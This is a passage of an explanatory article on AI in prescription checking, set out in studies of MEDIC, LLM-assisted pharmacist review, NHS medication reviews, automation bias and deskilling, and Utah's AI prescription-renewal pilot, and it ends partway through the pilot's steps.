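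These rules mostly check whether the directions are complete and consistent, and none checks whether the dose suits the patient. Pais and colleagues designed the extraction stage to copy what the prescriber wrote, including any mistakes. If the doctor accidentally typed "daily" for methotrexate, MEDIC would produce a clear label for a dangerous dose unless the catalogue listed an expected frequency for the drug. A pharmacist would have to catch the error at clinical review.

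MEDIC can help if the doctor writes "weekly" and the technician types "daily". It extracts the parts of both versions and flags any that differ. In a test, it flagged 95.1% of errors that pharmacists had previously caught. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that it did not match that figure in live use, and attribute this partly to unpredictable human behaviour and poor data.

The extraction stage made only six mistakes among 160,484 labelled parts. But the researchers made the test directions by shuffling parts of real ones, as they had for most of the training data. Real prescriptions contain phrases that these shuffled directions lack, so the stage may make mistakes more often in practice.

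### An advantage that came from stopping

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a larger language model that was trained on 1.5 million past directions and wrote each new direction as a whole. Reviewers checked suggestions for 1,200 prescriptions and counted those that would have caused a near miss if a technician had used them. The larger model made 1.51 times as many of these errors as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.31).

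MEDIC had answered only about 80% of the prescriptions, though. On those, the larger model made fewer errors than MEDIC, with a ratio of 0.58 (0.33 to 0.92). Amazon kept the actual counts confidential, but the ratios are enough to show where the errors fell. For every 100 errors by MEDIC:

| | MEDIC | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions MEDIC answered (about 80%) | 100 | 58 |
| Prescriptions MEDIC declined (about 20%) | 0 | 93 |
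| All | 100 | 151 |

MEDIC's whole advantage came from the prescriptions it declined. The larger model's error rate was about six times as high on these as on the others, so the five rules were good at picking out difficult cases. (Amazon rounded the 80% to the nearest 20%, so the true multiple could be from about 4 to 14.) The larger model's confidence score could not have identified the difficult cases, because it stayed high when the model was wrong.

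The zero in the table makes MEDIC look better than it should, because someone still has to type the directions for the prescriptions it declined, and the comparison leaves out their errors. MEDIC keeps its lead only if technicians make fewer than 51 errors on those prescriptions, or about 55% of the number the larger model made. That seems likely for trained staff.

On these figures, a combination of the two systems would have worked better than either alone. If MEDIC's rules had determined which prescriptions to answer and the larger model had written the directions, there would have been 58 errors instead of 100, with the same number of prescriptions left for technicians. Pais and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which newer language models help clean up the prescriber's text and assemble the directions before the guardrails apply.

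MEDIC's developers also tested Claude, a larger, general-purpose model, with up to ten worked examples in its instructions. Its best version made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC, and one error added a bedtime dose of insulin that could have killed the patient. Much stronger models have since replaced that version of Claude. In Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, Mohsen Bayati, one of the developers, explains that training hardly penalises a model for small slips such as changing "weekly" to "daily". The usual automatic scores also hardly penalise these slips because they measure how closely the wording matches a reference text. Claude scored slightly better than MEDIC on them.

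### What a fall in near misses means

Amazon Pharmacy then used MEDIC in production to replace an older system that combined rules with machine learning. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (26% to 40%). Technicians accepted suggestions 28.5% more often and made 44.3% fewer edits to the ones they accepted. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the pharmacy may have contributed.

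Near-miss counts include only the errors that pharmacists catch. Suppose technicians submit 150 wrong directions a month and pharmacists catch 120 of them, so 30 reach patients. If MEDIC cuts the errors to 100 and pharmacists still catch 80%, near misses fall by a third to 80, and 20 errors reach patients. But if there are still 150 errors and the tidy wording leads pharmacists to catch only 80 of them, near misses also fall to 80, while 70 errors reach patients.

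The first explanation is much more plausible, given how MEDIC performed in the earlier tests, but near misses alone can't rule out the second. Bayati calls near misses a proxy for errors, which is reasonable as long as pharmacists check as carefully as before. A pharmacy could test whether they do by having someone re-check a sample of approved labels against the original prescriptions.

### Pharmacists reviewing with a language model

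MEDIC works on the wording of one label. Clinical review is harder because the pharmacist has to consider the patient's illnesses, test results and other medicines. In Ong and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, pharmacists found 61% of the errors when they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 46% when they worked without it. The model alone found 51%.

The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although copilot mode's 10-point gain over the better of pharmacists alone and the model alone looks like complementarity. The most encouraging result was for errors that could cause serious harm. Copilot mode caught 66% of them, compared with 52% for the model alone and roughly 44% for pharmacists alone.

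Dosing errors were the exception, as pharmacists found fewer of them with the model's help. Ong and colleagues note that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that the model had learned from general text instead of curated dosing guidelines. Pharmacists may also have treated a dose as approved when the model made no comment on it. The drop could also be due to chance, but the overall average hid it, which is a reason to report results by type of error.

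Giving a model reference text does not always make it more accurate. When Ong and colleagues had their software search drug monographs and hospital protocols for relevant passages, Claude's accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had more success with a simpler method at a Shanghai hospital. Their software used each drug's code to find its package insert and gave the relevant sections to Qwen3-14B, a small model running on the hospital's own computers. If it found no match, it abstained and sent the drug to a pharmacist for manual review. The inserts cut the share of prescriptions on which the model hallucinated from 19.7% to 4.7%.

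Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real prescriptions from late 2025. For each prescription, one pharmacist used AI and the other did not. Senior colleagues had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

| | Problems caught (of 62) | Good prescriptions passed (of 151) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 | 142 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 62 | 136 | 93.0% |
| Pharmacist with AI | 61 | 146 | 97.2% |

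This is a complementarity of 4.2 points. The pharmacists correctly dismissed 10 of the AI's 15 false alarms, but they also dismissed one real problem. A split of 10 to 1 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the gain in accuracy is probably real.

It is unclear whether patients would be safer. The AI alone caught all 62 problems. Adding the pharmacist meant that one was missed, but it spared doctors ten unnecessary queries. That was worthwhile if the missed problem was a minor mismatch between a drug and a diagnosis, but it may not have been if the prescription was for something dangerous.

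By the original standard, none of the 136 prescriptions that the AI left unflagged had a problem, so the experiment can't show whether the pharmacists would have caught an error that the AI missed. Catching such errors is the main reason for having a pharmacist there. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may look less carefully at unflagged prescriptions.

The sample was also narrow. Of the 67 errors, 51 involved medicines that did not fit the recorded diagnosis, and none involved drug interactions. The software had no access to kidney function, allergies or past medicines. More experienced pharmacists might gain less. Because 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate, about 80% of the alerts were justified. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share of justified alerts would fall to 35% if 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

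### 277 patients in the NHS

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave a language model a much harder task. The model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025 for anyone to download, reviewed the full coded records of patients in north-west England. It had to determine whether anything about each patient's medicines needed changing, what the problem was and what to do about it. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients, a sample the researchers chose to include many complicated cases.

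The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, a sensitivity of 100%. It also flagged 12 of the 71 who had none. But it got every issue and the intervention right for only 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

Even that figure overstates the model's ability to fix problems, because 59 of the 130 patients had none. Of the 206 patients who needed a change, the model found all the issues in 121, and in 71 of those (34% of the 206) it also proposed the right intervention. So a pharmacist who received one of its warnings could be fairly sure that something was wrong, but would still have to work out much of what the problem was and how to fix it.

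Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interaction with a painkiller, without asking the specialist |
| Following a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting aspirin, a statin and other heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
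| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg as a duplicate, when together they make the intended 3.75 mg |
| Getting facts wrong | 25 | Stating that Monomil XL, a heart drug, contains clopidogrel |
| Choosing an unsafe way to reach a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were factual. Looking up ingredients in an official database would prevent some of those, but it would not show that an 80-year-old and her doctor may have stopped her heart drugs on purpose. The records contributed to the failures because they contained codes but no free-text notes. A pharmacist with the same record might also have been unsure, but could have phoned the surgery.

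The model had no way to ask for more information. In 42 patients it acted too soon on incomplete or outdated facts, and in another 12 it started or changed treatment when a test or a question should have come first. Together these make up about 30% of the failures. In one case it recommended apixaban 2.5 mg for a patient with atrial fibrillation without assessing the patient's bleeding risk. Normand and colleagues suggest that such systems should be able to request missing information, which would lead them to abstain in some cases instead of making a wrong recommendation.

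The researchers judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm and 43.5% would have caused mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. One failure, which involved stopping the heart drug verapamil abruptly, could have caused severe harm.

The perfect sensitivity is more doubtful, because the clinician saw the model's output before deciding whether it had missed anything, and nobody reviewed the patients independently. When Normand and colleagues ran the model again, patients it had not flagged the first time had a 37% chance of being flagged. At that rate, a second run would flag about 22 of the 59 patients for whom the model and the clinician had both found no problems. Some of those flags would be false alarms, but others might be problems that both had missed.

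### Tests with newer models

Models look better on exam-style tests. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, RxBench, from pharmacists' training textbooks. It covers 14 kinds of prescription error, from wrong doses to missing allergy tests. They tested 18 models on it and gave 100 of the questions to 27 hospital pharmacists. The leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. But the pharmacists took a two-hour exam without the reference books they would normally have at work.

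Models score lower on more realistic questions. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,547 prescribing decisions from real hospital records. For each decision, the model saw the patient's history and test results up to that point and had to pick the medicines, doses and routes the doctor had ordered from a list that also included five wrong options. The researchers created each wrong option by changing one fact in the reasoning behind a right one. For example, an antibiotic related to penicillin might be suitable if the patient weren't allergic to penicillin.

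The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set of options in 46.1% of the questions. This is better than it sounds, because the model has to judge every option correctly. If a question has three right options and five wrong ones, a model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, will get all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). In addition, the answer key was the doctor's own choice, and doctors sometimes choose badly. Accuracy on the whole set still matters most for a patient who needs all their medicines to be right.

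The mistakes in RxEval resemble those in the NHS records. Models overlooked facts stated in the patient's record or failed to draw the clinical conclusion from them. Extra training on medical text added at most 2.2 points to their scores on a measure that gives credit for partly right answers. GPT-4o, which gets over 89% on a standard test of medical knowledge, scored 58.9 on that measure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1.

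*Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, October 2026) tested five chatbots on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, containing 270 known problems. Kimi K2 found 70% of the problems and ChatGPT only 45%. These scores are lower than one might expect for the paper's date, but the version of ChatGPT was GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already well out of date when the researchers ran the test in April 2026. The headline score also did not penalize false alarms, so a model that flagged everything could have scored very well.

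In this test, Qwen3.5-Plus spotted 17% of the medicines that did not fit the diagnosis. In the Shanghai hospital, the much smaller Qwen3-14B flagged every prescription with that kind of error when it was given the package insert. The comparison is rough, because the competition prescriptions may have been harder and Huang and colleagues required the right reason as well as a flag. But it suggests that a hospital may gain more by giving a model the right documents than by buying a larger model.

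Newer models are also better without such help. In *AI Consilium*, a test of second opinions on 190 difficult published cases, GPT-5.6 Sol came first on every component. However, no clinicians used the advice, and another language model scored it. The 2026 experiment in which pharmacists worked with a language model on real prescriptions used a small model from 2025, so how pharmacists would perform with a much stronger one is still mostly inference.

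### The argument that the AI does better alone

If an AI is more accurate than the clinician who checks it, the clinician may make its decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence for this, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

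*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports these effects in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People and AI working together outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced its performance by 0.54.

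The experiments predate current models, but better models strengthen the argument because they increase the number of tasks on which AI outperforms people. MIT Sloan reports that human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions. Drafting a label is closer to making a decision, since a methotrexate label, for example, has only one acceptable dosing frequency.

In medicine, the usual example is the trial by Goh and colleagues from late 2023. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the diagnostic cases, far above the physicians who used it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial that compared showing advice first and second, set out to close that gap with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. It largely did, although the AI alone still had the highest average. Here are the results beside those of the other experiments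 that measured all three:

| Experiment and model | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Together minus the better alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% | −16 |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, advice first | 75% | 87% | 85% | −2 |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% | −4.9 |
| Ong and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 51% | 61% | +10 |
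| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% | +4.2 |

Both positive results come from pharmacists checking prescriptions, although the scores measure different things and the gaps for Everett and Ong could be due to chance. In Ong's experiment, the AI was hardly better than the pharmacists, which gives each more opportunity to correct the other's mistakes. Liu's alerts included the relevant part of the package insert, so a pharmacist could check each one in seconds, whereas a physician with a difficult diagnosis has nothing so definite to check against.

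### What the person has to get right

A clinician who reviews an AI's answers improves on them only if:

wrong answers corrected > right answers spoiled

In the Shanghai experiment, pharmacists corrected 10 of the AI's 15 wrong judgments and changed 1 of its 198 right ones to a wrong one. In Chanda and colleagues' CORA study, physicians ended up right in 31 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right.

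A better AI makes this test harder to pass. Suppose that pharmacists always correct two thirds of the AI's wrong verdicts and wrongly overturn 0.5% of the right ones, about the rates in Shanghai. If the AI is wrong about 700 of 10,000 prescriptions, they correct 467 verdicts and wrongly overturn about 47. If a newer AI is wrong about only 50, they correct 33 and wrongly overturn about 50. They now introduce more errors than they fix, even though their rates haven't changed. The review would still be worth having if each correction prevented a serious overdose and each new error only delayed a prescription.

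One reply from defenders of human review is that the AI in these experiments was not really working alone. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without physicians. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case, and the researchers had carefully refined the instructions to GPT-4. GPT-4's 16-point lead over physicians with conventional resources had a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30 points, because it rested on three runs of six cases. In a pharmacy, somebody still has to notice that the patient looks unwell or that the weight on file is four years old.

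Another reply is that the physicians had the wrong tools or too little practice. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that nobody tested why GPT-4's lead disappeared when physicians used it. Everett's results partly support this reply, since a better design brought physicians close to the AI's own score, but they do not show that physicians improved on that score.

The task matters too. In a second trial from Goh's group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat and follow up patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (2.7 to 10.2) than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *AI Consilium* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone either.

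The most useful reply for pharmacy is that clinicians can know things the AI does not. In most of these experiments, both worked from the same written case, which removed the clinician's main advantage. Of the 178 failures in the NHS evaluation, 153 involved context rather than facts, and a pharmacist who knew the patient or the local clinic could have corrected many of them. This advantage would shrink if the AI could read the free-text notes and send the patient a question, but some of it would remain as long as patients tell their pharmacist things that nobody writes down.

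*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that experiments have rarely found complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Most of those experiments, however, had a person review every case. Dividing the cases between people and the AI, as MEDIC does, prevents reviewers from changing correct answers to wrong ones in the cases the AI handles. Utah's pilot of autonomous renewals divides cases more crudely, by limiting the AI to a list of 192 common drugs (Technology Networks, *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*).

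Nobody yet has rules for a full medication review that are as simple as "stop if there is no frequency". One option is to run the model several times and pass the case to a pharmacist if the answers differ. In the NHS evaluation, the quality of the model's output was highly consistent across ten runs for only 27 of 190 patients, so a strict version of this rule would have sent about 86% of patients to a pharmacist. It would also have missed any mistake that the model made in every run.

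## Speed, attention and skill when the AI is usually right

When an AI system passes its doubtful cases to a pharmacist, the easy prescriptions need little thought, and the rest are harder than the average prescription used to be. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest.

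Operators also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails, using skills they no longer practise. Bainbridge described how experienced operators correct a process with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make the output swing around its target. Experienced operators may lose this skill if they spend long enough only watching. She also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by hand, but their successors would not have.

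The first pharmacists to supervise dosing software learned to work out doses themselves. A pharmacist who qualifies in ten years may have seen the software's answer on nearly every prescription since training. Both would need to notice that the weight on an apixaban patient's record is four years old, but only the earlier pharmacist would have routinely asked for the weight before calculating a dose.

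### Attention, rarity and practice

People who watch for an occasional signal get worse at spotting it over time, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for much more than half an hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have only just started looking, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and it shows most clearly when the AI is switched off.

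| | Cause | Likely timescale | How a pharmacy could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Long, uneventful monitoring | Minutes to hours | Compare the planted errors that staff catch early and late in a session |
| Low-prevalence effect | Few of the items are wrong | As soon as people expect few errors | Test the same errors among many others and among few |
| Deskilling | Too little practice | Probably months or years | Test staff without the AI, before and after a period of using it |

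A break may restore a tired pharmacist's attention, but it will not address the rarity of errors or teach a forgotten dosing rule. Fatigue, rare errors and lost skill all differ from automation bias, since even an alert, skilled pharmacist can give the AI's answer too much weight.

### Errors that pharmacists hardly ever see

Some of the best clinical evidence on rare targets comes from breast screening. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. No patients were waiting for results in the second session, which may explain some of the difference.

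Laboratory experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets are rare, people mainly become more willing to answer "nothing there", while their ability to see the target changes less. This is partly sensible, because most suspicions are then false alarms. But it means a pharmacist could see an odd-looking tablet, decide it is probably fine, and move on.

An accurate AI makes the remaining errors rarer still. If 1.5% of a pharmacy's 1,300 weekly prescriptions are wrong, about 20 errors a week reach the check. An AI that catches 95% of them leaves one. Suppose that a pharmacist used to miss 20% of errors and now misses half of those the AI leaves:

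pharmacist alone: 19.5 × 0.20 ≈ 3.9 missed a week

AI, then pharmacist: 19.5 × 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.5 missed a week

Patients are much safer with the AI in this example, provided that the pharmacist acts on its correct warnings. But a manager would overestimate the pharmacist's check by relying on a catch rate measured when errors were common. If the manager assumed that the pharmacist still missed only 20%, they would expect 0.2 missed errors a week, less than half the true number.

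### Eighteen draft messages, four of them faulty

Doctors increasingly use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 such drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained serious errors: a misspelt medicine name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

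In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts on average, yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use. At least 13 doctors missed each error, five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed the error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. They may, for example, have improved the tone of a message without adding that the parent needed to go to hospital. A clinic that counted edits as proof of careful review would be wrong about those doctors.

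The researchers suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That may have contributed, but 18 messages make a short session, and errors in 22% of them are not rare. It seems at least as likely that a finished reply led the doctors to focus on its wording rather than on what it left out. The experiment had no group writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many of these doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft.

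Careful review would also take up much of the time that drafts are supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that New York University researchers found drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. A doctor who spent another 20 seconds looking for omissions would save no time. In a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, drafts often lacked clinical context, and Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that they could add to clinicians' editing work.

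### Ten seconds for each image

Time pressure can make any of these problems worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested its effect on 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a small image-recognition model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

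Laboratories often need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), a participant had been right alone but followed the AI to a wrong answer, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. In another 29 assessments, participants followed the AI from a wrong answer to a right one. On average, though, AI made the percentage estimates more accurate, and participants did better with AI under time pressure (an average error of 12.2 points) than without AI or time pressure (13.6).

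The 7% is a share of all assessments, so it depends on how often this AI was wrong. It may also include some ordinary inconsistency. A pathologist who estimates 26% one week might estimate 24% two weeks later without any advice. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the data don't show how often that happens.

In the cases where AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, the average error was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. The researchers interpret this as evidence that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

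There is better evidence that people in a hurry lean more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the AI's:

final estimate = own estimate + weight × (AI's estimate − own estimate)

The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. At these weights, a pathologist who first estimates 20% when the AI estimates 40% would give a final estimate of 29.6% without time pressure and 30.8% with it. Even if the two initial estimates were 50 points apart, the extra weight would move the final estimate by only 3 points. This average shift is too small to explain an 8-point increase in error, so chance or a few unusually large changes of mind probably explain part of the increase.

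A pharmacist who has to accept or reject a dose can't move part of the way towards the AI's answer, so giving that answer the same extra weight might have no effect on most prescriptions and reverse the decision on a few. The pressure of a pharmacy queue also differs from that of a countdown because it lasts all day and the pharmacist can decide which patients wait.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

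The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. One measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The examination date determined whether doctors had AI, so the same doctors continued to work both with and without it. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

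This was an observational comparison of 1,443 examinations, and the patients in the two periods differed. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. Other differences may have lowered it. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and it is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to examination without AI. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests seasonal changes as another possible explanation.

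Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They averaged 28 years of experience, and three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark one. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. If that habit carried over to examinations without AI, it might disappear once the AI was permanently removed.

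A Norwegian trial tested what happens after that. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
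| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, which weighs against lasting deskilling but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is not much smaller than the Polish drop. The measure also wouldn't reflect a decline in finding the smallest polyps.

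The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the AI was gone, almost none of that improvement remained after adjustment for differences between patients, so it isn't clear that using AI had improved their own skill. A pharmacy shouldn't assume that new staff learn dosing rules by approving correct doses.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its rooms. Over three years, they found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations without AI. A letter in response, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter suggests that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial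 growths at the expense of dangerous ones.

That would be a failure of attention while the AI is on, which a test of unaided skill would not detect. But the letter's explanation conflicts with a larger body of evidence. Zhou cites 22 studies with over 19,000 patients, in which doctors found advanced growths in slightly more patients with AI (12.7%) than without it (11.5%).

Based on the colonoscopy studies, a temporary change in how doctors scan the image seems more plausible than a permanent loss of skill. The studies provide little evidence about whether a pharmacist who stops calculating doses will forget the rules, because recalling a rule is a different ability from scanning an image.

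### If each check takes half the time

Suppose that a pharmacist has 400 minutes a day for checking 200 prescriptions. Every prescription needs a one-minute routine check, and one in ten also needs judgment, such as deciding whether a frail patient should still take an anticoagulant. An AI system then halves the time for routine checks, and management doubles the volume:

| | Before AI | With AI, same volume | With AI, double volume |
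|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Minutes on routine checks | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Minutes left for judgment | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Prescriptions needing judgment | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Minutes for each of these | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Each difficult case gets half as much time as it did before the AI arrived, although the pharmacist spends no longer on routine checks. In general:

minutes per difficult case = (minutes available − prescriptions × minutes per routine check) ÷ number of difficult cases

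The pharmacy could raise its volume by a third, to about 267 prescriptions, and still spend ten minutes on each difficult case. It could double its volume without cutting that time only if routine checks took no time.

Halving the time is also an optimistic assumption. In the Michigan trial, pharmacists with the histogram saved less than a second on most product checks. If routine checks became only 7% faster, as message replies did in the New York study, doubling the volume would leave 42 seconds for each difficult case. Managers should measure the time saved in their own pharmacy before they set new targets.

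Large cuts in workload can be compatible with safety. *Augmentation or erosion* describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. But most of the reduction came from having one radiologist instead of two read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk, rather than from radiologists reading faster.

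### What might help

Pharmacy trials offer little guidance on remedies, so the case for each one rests mostly on evidence from other fields or on reasoning about its likely effects. The Michigan sessions were short and included many misfills, so they couldn't show what happens when misfills are rare, over a long shift, or after months of using AI. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (2026) reports that the UK's Royal College of Pharmacy wants more evaluation of how AI affects pharmacy work.

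Planted errors are the best supported, at least as a measurement. The mammography experiment shows that a hospital can plant cases in ordinary work and learn something a laboratory test would miss. Planting errors is less promising as a way to make errors seem common. If the AI leaves one error a week among 1,300 prescriptions, planting 12 more raises the share to only 1%. Reaching 10% would take more than 140 planted errors a week, and staff would have to intercept every one.

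Short practice sessions may work better. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that brief periods of searching for common targets, with feedback after each answer, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. A pharmacist could start a shift by judging 20 photographs, half of them misfills, and seeing the answers. The volunteers in those experiments were not checking medicines, so a pharmacy should test whether this helps by planting errors.

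The evidence that regular work without AI preserves skills is weaker than its popularity suggests. The Polish doctors kept doing examinations without AI, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. Working without AI is more useful for checking whether skills have declined, but patients lose the AI's protection during that work. By the earlier estimates, doing a tenth of 10,000 fills without the black-box aid would let through one or two more misfills. Pharmacists can avoid that risk by practising on old prescriptions or by choosing a dose before they see the AI's answer.

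Rotating staff between tasks should help most where someone verifies photographs for hours at a time, as in a mail-order pharmacy. In a community pharmacy, where customers and phone calls already interrupt the pharmacist constantly, more switching might do harm. Rotation also doesn't change how rare errors are, and a pharmacist who rotates away from the only task that uses a particular skill gets less practice at it.

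Limits on volume address time pressure directly, and the pathology experiment gives some reason to think they would reduce reliance on the AI. But a cap of 250 prescriptions a day counts a repeat prescription for a healthy adult and a new anticoagulant for a frail one as the same amount of work. Protecting a minimum time for difficult cases would be better, because the pharmacy would then have to reduce volume or add staff when it received more of them.

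Advocates of AI often promise that pharmacists will spend the time it saves with patients. University of Utah College of Pharmacy's *Dear Abby, PharmD* (2026) repeats this promise, which is a forecast and not a measurement of how pharmacists have used the time. In the Australian pharmacies that Karia and colleagues observed, halving dispensing time could roughly double counselling time, if AI could speed up every part of dispensing and managers did not use the freed time for more prescriptions.

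More counselling would also give patients more chances to catch errors. But pharmacists save only a few seconds per check, so they can't fit a ten-minute conversation between checks. Someone has to schedule the conversation and take the pharmacist off the checking queue for it.

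## Letting AI decide without review of each case

An AI system saves professionals the most time when nobody reviews each of its decisions. Utah is working towards this for repeat prescriptions. Since early 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, to renew a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed. The plan is for the system to send most renewals straight to the pharmacy while physicians check a sample. According to the latest accounts, a physician still approves every renewal, so the pilot has not yet tested the system without review of each case.

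### From photograph to pharmacy

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, a request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or the bottle.
2. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
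3. The AI asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests.
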